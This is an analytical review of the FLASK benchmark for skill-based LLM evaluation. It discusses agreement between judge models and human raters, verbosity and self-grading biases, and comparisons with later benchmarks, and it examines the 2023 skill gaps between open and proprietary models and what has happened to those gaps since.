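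Comparing different judges is a harder test, and the overall alpha fell to 0.471. Changing the judge from GPT-4 to Claude also changed how far apart the evaluated models appeared to be. The judges agreed least on Logical Robustness, which Ye and colleagues attributed to differences in the judges' own reasoning ability. This seems likely, since GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with the students much less than GPT-4 did. Strangely, the three judges agreed with each other more on Readability than GPT-4 agreed with itself across reruns. The reruns used a setting that makes a model's output more random, which might be part of the reason.

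Judge models can agree with each other more closely than they agree with people. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained an open judge partly on feedback written by GPT-4. On FLASK's responses, its scores correlated at 0.659 with those of a November 2023 version of GPT-4, but at only 0.555 with the human scores. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental-health conversations, generally found the same pattern among judges from separate companies: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A high correlation between judges could mean that they detect something real that people miss, or that they share the same errors.

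### When the judge wrote the reference answer

GPT-4's accuracy depends heavily on the reference answer, so it matters who wrote it. GPT-4 wrote some of FLASK's reference answers itself, but Ye and colleagues didn't say how many.

The human study can't rule out a bias from the reference answers, because the students saw them too. If GPT-4 wrote a reference answer with a factual error, it would probably mark down a response that got the fact right, and a student who didn't know the subject might do the same. Their agreement would raise the correlation even though both were wrong. The students came from a range of majors, but each scored instances from many fields, so they must often have relied on the reference.

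In *SPRI*, Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) found that later judges often overlooked the rubric and relied on the reference answer. They therefore removed reference answers from their own tests. Ye and colleagues could have checked for this problem by reporting the correlation separately for instances with GPT-4's references and instances with references from the original datasets. Having experts score some responses without seeing any reference would have been an even better check.

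### Do longer responses get higher scores?

Judge models tend to give longer responses higher scores, which is known as verbosity bias. To test for it, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make its own responses to FLASK-Hard wordier while keeping the content. They counted how often GPT-4 gave the longer version a different score from the original. Scores changed most often when GPT-4 gave a single overall score, less often when it used skill rubrics, and least often when it used the checklists written for each instance.

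The result supports finer scoring, but again the comparison isn't quite even. FLASK left out Completeness and Conciseness when testing the skill rubrics and checklists because those two skills should depend on length, whereas an overall score can't leave them out. The skill-agnostic prompt covers depth and detail, so some of the changes in its scores may have been reasonable.

An unchanged score isn't necessarily correct. A judge that gave every response a 3 would have passed this test perfectly. The checklists also produced lower scores in general, which may account for some of their stability, since a response that already has a 1 can't be marked down further for being wordy. The test covered only 89 instances and one model's responses.

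Across the twelve models on the full test set, average response length correlated much more weakly with Logical Correctness (0.147) than with Completeness (0.737). The team took this as further evidence that scoring by skill reduces verbosity bias. But they didn't report how length correlated with an overall score, so these figures don't show that the bias was any larger without the skills.

The correlation with length was highest for Insightfulness, at 0.763. This is more worrying than the figure for Completeness, because an original idea doesn't have to be long. GPT-4 may have mistaken length for insight, or the more capable models may have written more. Averages for twelve models can't distinguish between these explanations. Twelve averages are also too few to conclude much from the middling correlations, such as 0.478 for Comprehension, because a correlation across twelve points must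 reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Checklists against people

FLASK's checklists were the most stable under padding, but Ye and colleagues never compared them with human scores. Some of the same researchers later ran a related test with a new benchmark, *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025). It has 765 instances covering 77 tasks and nine capabilities, including planning, tool use and safety. Each instance has its own rubric, which describes every score from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote about half by hand, had GPT-4 draft the rest from those examples, and checked each other's work. People then rated 3,236 responses.

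The team had judge models score these responses with three kinds of criteria: FLASK's skill rubrics, rubrics written for each instance, and a general rubric from MT-Bench, an earlier chatbot benchmark, that covers qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The instance-specific rubrics agreed best with human judgement. But FLASK's skill rubrics did worse than the general one, which contradicts the original paper's main finding about reliability.

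Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,780 of the human-rated responses, leaving out the multilingual tasks. These are the Pearson correlations for four judges without reference answers:

| Criteria | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | Prometheus-2-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a score | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 |
| MT-Bench rubric | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 |
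| FLASK rubrics | 0.358 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.294 |
| Instance rubrics written by a model | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 |
| BiGGen Bench's own instance rubrics | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

FLASK's rubrics did slightly worse with all four judges than asking how well the response addressed the instruction. They did clearly worse than the MT-Bench rubric with the two better judges and about as well as it with the other two.

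Kim and colleagues suggested that the results conflict because the benchmarks were built differently. FLASK started with twelve skills and matched them to suitable instructions, while BiGGen Bench started with tasks and gave each one its own criteria. FLASK's skills may fit those tasks badly. If so, each study favoured the criteria designed for its own data. The BiGGen Bench result still undermines the general claim that finer criteria bring a judge's scores closer to human scores, but it doesn't show that FLASK's rubrics fail on FLASK's own instructions.

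The results for instance-specific criteria also depend on who writes the criteria. In the table, rubrics written by a model did worse than the benchmark's own, which people had written or checked. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found something similar on RewardBench, where a judge has to pick the better of two responses. Criteria that they generated for each question did worse than a fixed set of general ones, especially on harder examples. FLASK's checklists fall in between, since GPT-4 drafted the questions and people only removed the bad ones. The checklists may well agree with people better than the skill rubrics do, but that needs to be tested separately.

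BiGGen Bench found a correlation of only 0.05 between a response's length and its score, across 78,795 scores from GPT-4 Turbo. This isn't directly comparable to FLASK's 0.763 for Insightfulness, because it is based on individual responses rather than averages for whole models. Still, scoring with a detailed rubric for each instance seems compatible with very little verbosity bias.

### How later judges compare

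Other researchers have reused FLASK's human scores to test new judges. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) both introduced small open judges and compared them with larger models. Their results, along with those from the studies above, give the following Pearson correlations:

| Judge | Correlation with FLASK's human scores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 0.732 | Ye and colleagues |
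| LMUnit-70B | 0.720 | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 0.690 | *Atla Selene Mini* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.687 | *Atla Selene Mini* |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.679 | Kim and colleagues |
| FARE-20B | 0.649 | *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* |
| Selene Mini | 0.613 | *Atla Selene Mini* |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | Kim and colleagues |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.555 | Kim and colleagues |

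Small differences in the table mean little, because the teams used different prompts. For example, Prometheus 2 scores one criterion at a time, while FLASK scores skills together, which can let one skill interfere with another. The top scores changed little in two years. Open judges caught up with GPT-4, but no model in the table clearly passed it. Noise in the students' scores is probably part of the reason, since the estimated limit of 0.86 applies to every judge. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

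Newer judges do better on tasks with clearer answers. Han and colleagues had 54 models compare responses with a correct answer and mark them as right, partly right or wrong. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average mark from three expert annotators, and 27 of those agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, or better. In *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with human judgements, though it disagreed with them by a wide margin in 50 of 450 cases.

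Results vary much more when the judgement is less clear-cut. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 medical studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. GPT-4o reached only 0.483 on the safety of counselling responses. People can also agree with each other much more closely than a judge agrees with them. For *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal AI agents, two authors scored 48 samples without seeing each other's scores or the judge's. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other 97.9% of the time, but the judge, MiniMax-M2.7, was that close to their average only 68.8% of the time.

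## The skill gaps FLASK found between open and proprietary models

Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 score four open and four proprietary chat models on the full test set. The proprietary models were the versions available in May and June 2023, and the newest open one, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, came out that July. The results are now mainly of historical interest because open models have become much better since then.

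The table shows ten of the twelve skills for five of the models. Labels such as 13B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Vicuna and Tülu are both built on LLaMA, an earlier Meta model. Vicuna's developers trained it further on 70,000 GPT-3.5 responses that users had shared online, while Tülu's developers used 490,000 examples from people and models.

| Skill | Vicuna-13B | Tülu-65B | Llama 2 Chat 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
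|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Robustness | 2.26 | 2.66 | 2.59 | 3.94 | 4.22 |
| Logical Correctness | 2.57 | 3.09 | 2.90 | 3.77 | 4.22 |
| Logical Efficiency | 2.85 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 4.26 | 4.54 |
| Factuality | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.22 |
| Insightfulness | 3.03 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Completeness | 3.44 | 3.32 | 3.90 | 3.79 | 4.26 |
| Metacognition | 3.45 | 3.03 | 4.05 | 3.77 | 4.32 |
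| Readability | 4.65 | 4.57 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.85 |
| Conciseness | 4.36 | 4.40 | 3.95 | 4.56 | 4.69 |
| Harmlessness | 4.50 | 4.46 | 4.92 | 4.90 | 4.86 |

Vicuna trailed GPT-3.5 by 1.68 points on Logical Robustness and 1.20 on Logical Correctness, but by only 0.21 on Readability. Ye and colleagues concluded that open models could almost fully imitate GPT-3.5 in Problem Handling and User Alignment, but lagged far behind in Logical Thinking and Background Knowledge. Vicuna also did much worse than GPT-3.5 on Math and Coding questions.

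The figures support this conclusion better for logic than for knowledge. Vicuna's gap on Factuality was 0.53, not much more than its 0.44 on Comprehension, which belongs to Problem Handling. Readability scores are all close to 5, which leaves little room for a large gap. Still, 1.68 points is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5.

Llama 2 Chat, an open model, beat GPT-3.5 on Insightfulness, Completeness and Metacognition. Its lead on the first two may come partly from longer responses, which tend to score higher on both skills; its Conciseness score was low. Its Metacognition score could partly reflect caution, because the rubric gives top marks for declining to answer. But on all five logic and knowledge skills, the lowest-scoring of GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 beat the best of the four open models.

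### Copying style and copying reasoning

A model trained on GPT-3.5's responses can match its readability without matching its logic. Ye and colleagues thought this was because such training passes on a stronger model's style more readily than its reasoning or knowledge. They cited Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, who had reached a similar conclusion without skill scores two months earlier in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

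Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. About 70 crowd workers compared their responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal or better. Yet on automatically marked tests of general knowledge, factual recall and coding, the imitation models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same confident format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss such errors.

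Imitation could transfer more than style, however, if the training data concentrated on one task. When the researchers trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written question-and-answer pairs about facts found in Wikipedia, its accuracy on similar questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. A broad collection of chats contained too few examples of each ability to have this effect.

Ye and colleagues tested whether training on a stronger model's responses would help. They compared Alpaca-13B, which was trained on responses from an older OpenAI model, with a version trained on GPT-4's responses. The second version scored higher than the first on every skill, but lower than GPT-3.5 on all of them. They suggested that starting from a better model than LLaMA might help more than training on better responses. Improving the starting model was also Gudibande and colleagues' main recommendation.

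FLASK's own evidence for that remedy is mixed. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which has a newer base model, did only slightly better than Vicuna-13B on logic and knowledge, but much better on Insightfulness and Completeness. The two models also had different chat training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, also had a small effect. StableVicuna, a version of Vicuna trained this way, gained between 0.04 and 0.09 on the three logical skills and scored lower on the other nine. In this comparison, Vicuna-13B scores 4.93 for Harmlessness and 3.71 for Metacognition, against 4.50 and 3.45 in the main results. Perhaps the team used an earlier version of the test set or judge. Vicuna's Logical Robustness score hardly changes (2.27 against 2.26), so the largest gap still holds, but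 differences of a few tenths between the paper's tables are not very reliable.

### Model size and difficulty

Tülu came in four sizes trained on the same data, which made it useful for studying scale. Ye and colleagues found that all three logical skills improved rapidly from 7B to 65B, while Readability, Harmlessness and Metacognition improved slowly. Metacognition nearly stopped improving after 7B, Insightfulness after 13B, and Logical Efficiency and Conciseness after 30B.

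Ye and colleagues took this to mean that small models can acquire some skills, but other skills require larger models. They therefore suggested that a 7B open model might be enough for casual chat, while complex reasoning might justify paying for a proprietary model.

However, a skill can plateau before a model has mastered it. Tülu-65B scored only 3.03 on Metacognition, well below the 3.88 of WizardLM-13B, a much smaller LLaMA model also trained on GPT-3.5's responses. Tülu-65B also had the lowest Insightfulness score of all eight models. Its training data probably limited these skills, in which case adding parameters couldn't help much.

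Increasing the size of the Tülu models helped most on easy instructions. The larger models came closest to GPT-3.5 on instructions that need only simple everyday knowledge. This pattern would be easy to miss in an average over all difficulties, and it suggests that a developer who tested only simple requests would have overestimated how far open models had caught up.

### The hardest instructions

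On FLASK-Hard, the 89 most difficult instances, even the proprietary models did badly in logic. These are scores from the ordinary skill rubrics:

| Skill | GPT-4, full set | GPT-4, Hard | Bard, full set | Bard, Hard | Vicuna, full set | Vicuna, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Correctness | 4.22 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 1.70 | 2.57 | 1.22 |
| Logical Robustness | 4.22 | 3.31 | 3.47 | 2.08 | 2.26 | 2.15 |
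| Factuality | 4.22 | 3.40 | 3.76 | 2.96 | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| Insightfulness | 3.80 | 4.17 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.03 | 2.58 |
| Metacognition | 4.32 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 3.79 | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| Harmlessness | 4.86 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.67 |

Bard's score for Logical Correctness halved, and GPT-4's fell by 1.22 points. But the gap between open models and GPT-3.5 didn't grow. Vicuna trailed GPT-3.5 by 1.08 points on Logical Correctness, slightly less than on the full set, because GPT-3.5's score also dropped, to 2.30. Vicuna's score couldn't drop much further, since the lowest possible score is 1.

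Vicuna's drops on Metacognition and Harmlessness are more surprising. Ye and colleagues had named Metacognition among the skills that open models could almost fully imitate, yet Vicuna scored 2.26 on these 89 instances, against GPT-3.5's 3.16. Eight of the instances are jailbreaks, which may explain the fall in Harmlessness. Vicuna seems to have learned to respond safely to ordinary requests but not to resist deliberate attempts to get around its training. Not every open model had this weakness, since WizardLM scored a perfect 5 on Harmlessness.

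All of these numbers are based on few instances. The averages are consistent with about 27 instances for Logical Correctness and only 12 each for Insightfulness and Harmlessness, so GPT-4's apparent improvement on Insightfulness could come from a handful of responses. The mix of tasks also affects the results. A later paper reprints one of the nine chess puzzles, and its labels include Logical Correctness. If the other eight have that label too, chess makes up about a third of the Logical Correctness instances, and the steep drop in that skill partly reflects how badly 2023 models played chess.

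### How much the gap depended on the judge

Human scores support the main pattern. In the study with student labelers, Vicuna and Alpaca trailed GPT-3.5 and Bard by more in logic and knowledge than in other skills. But the labelers scored only these four models on 200 instructions, so there are no human scores for Tülu, Llama 2 Chat or GPT-4.

When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude as the judge, scores rose for Logical Thinking and fell for User Alignment, and the gap between open and proprietary models in logic and factuality shrank greatly. They thought the gap shrank because Claude lacked the reasoning ability and knowledge to notice the open models' mistakes. They pointed out that Claude agreed less with the students than GPT-4 did.

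This is plausible, since a judge that can't follow a proof may give a high score to one that only looks right. But the team's evidence that Claude was weak in these areas included its FLASK scores, which came from GPT-4. Those scores don't clearly single Claude out either, since its 3.66 for Logical Correctness was just below GPT-3.5's 3.77. Claude could also see the reference answer, so on many instances it only had to compare two answers. Agreement with the students is a good reason to prefer GPT-4's scores, but the true size of the gap remains uncertain, especially for models that no student scored.

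Bias towards familiar writing probably doesn't explain the gap between Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Vicuna learned from GPT-3.5's responses, so a judge biased towards OpenAI's style should have favoured both. Gudibande and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found a similar divide between style and substance on benchmarks with automatic marking and no judge model.

The scores for GPT-4 itself are much less reliable. It graded its own responses and came first on every skill except Readability and Harmlessness. Judge models tend to give higher scores to writing that resembles their own, and the human study didn't include GPT-4, so we can't tell how much this raised its scores. GPT-4 was probably the strongest of the eight models in 2023, but the exact size of its lead over GPT-3.5 or Claude means little.

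### What has happened to the gap since

Open models surpassed the proprietary models of 2023 long ago. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that both open and closed models had effectively solved GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. FLASK took nine of its instances from GSM8K.

The best proprietary models have also improved, so a gap remains. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the most capable open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

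A single index can't show whether logic is still the main weakness, but open models' lag still seems to vary by ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Later work overturned the broad claim that reasoning is hard to copy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning, and they became strong at competition mathematics. Reasoning traces include the working and concentrate on problems where it matters, whereas models like Vicuna had learned mostly from finished chat responses, which often leave it out.

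This fits surprisingly well with Gudibande and colleagues' exception that imitation works when there is plenty of data for the ability in question. It also fits their advice about starting models, since the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek started from were far more capable than the original LLaMA. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the traces and how much from the starting models.

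Copying some reasoning ability also didn't bring open models level with the best proprietary ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing? Evidence from WeirdML* reports that, on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, R1 and its open successors had still not caught up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, eleven months after o1's preview appeared. That result dates from 2025 and concerns one kind of task, but it shows that a model can gain a great deal from reasoning data and still trail the proprietary frontier.

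### Later systems scored with FLASK

Researchers have since used FLASK to evaluate systems that combine several models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges six open models in three layers. Each model in a layer takes the previous layer's responses as input and generates an improved one, and a final model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, merges the results.

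The combination beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, on five skills: Logical Correctness, Factuality, Insightfulness, Completeness and Metacognition. It also beat Qwen1.5-110B-Chat working alone on seven skills, including all three logical ones, but lost on Conciseness because its responses were slightly wordier. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with those of an earlier GPT-4 and adjusts for length, the combination won 65.1% of the time and GPT-4o won 57.5%. FLASK's separate skill scores showed the loss in Conciseness, which an overall win rate would not have shown.

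Wen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-MoA*, extended the method by having the models criticise one another's responses before merging them. Their system combined models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. They tested it on several benchmarks, including FLASK-Hard, the only part of FLASK they used. On FLASK-Hard it came first on ten of the twelve skills, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were more concise, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better on Logical Efficiency.

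Both papers chart their FLASK averages without giving the numbers, which makes small leads hard to assess. Wen and colleagues didn't name their FLASK judge. Wang and colleagues named the judges for their other two benchmarks when describing their set-up, but not the one for FLASK. The omission matters in *Attention-MoA* because Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the system's final responses and judged another of the paper's tests. If it also judged FLASK-Hard, it graded its own writing, which could have inflated the system's lead over Gemini or GPT-4.1. It is less likely to have inflated the lead over the original Mixture-of-Agents, which used the same final model in this comparison.

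Two worked examples in *Attention-MoA* include scores. In one, a chess puzzle, the original method proposed an illegal move and got 1 for Logical Correctness, while the new method found the checkmate and clearly deserved its higher score of 5.

The other example is a question about a philosopher's objection to certain arguments against the death penalty. Two older methods scored 4 on Harmlessness, Completeness and Factuality, and *Attention-MoA* scored 5 on all three. Its response was more complete, but the other two were no more dangerous or biased. The judge seems to have based the Harmlessness score on a general impression of quality, which makes the paper's reported lead on that skill harder to interpret.

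### A judge that is no longer available

The 2023 scores came from the GPT-4 version gpt-4-0613. In April 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Deprecations* page that it would shut this version down on October 23. Its November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the model, so it is almost certainly gone from the standard service. OpenAI offers dedicated access to some retired models, but few researchers are likely to arrange that to repeat an old evaluation.

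New FLASK scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those in the 2023 table. Suppose a new judge gives a new model 3.9 for Logical Correctness. That looks better than GPT-3.5's 3.77, but the new judge might have given GPT-3.5 a 4.1. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct for this, because when Claude replaced GPT-4 as the judge, scores rose for some skills and fell for others, and the gaps between models changed.

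Researchers can still compare new models with those from 2023, because Ye and colleagues released the older models' responses and GPT-4's evaluations of them. A new judge can score both the old responses and a new model's responses with the same labels, references and rubrics. Comparing its scores for the old responses with GPT-4's would also show where the two judges disagree. An open judge would be safer, since anyone who keeps a copy of its weights can use it again. Another proprietary judge would eventually be retired too, and OpenAI already plans to shut down the remaining GPT-4o versions in January 2027.
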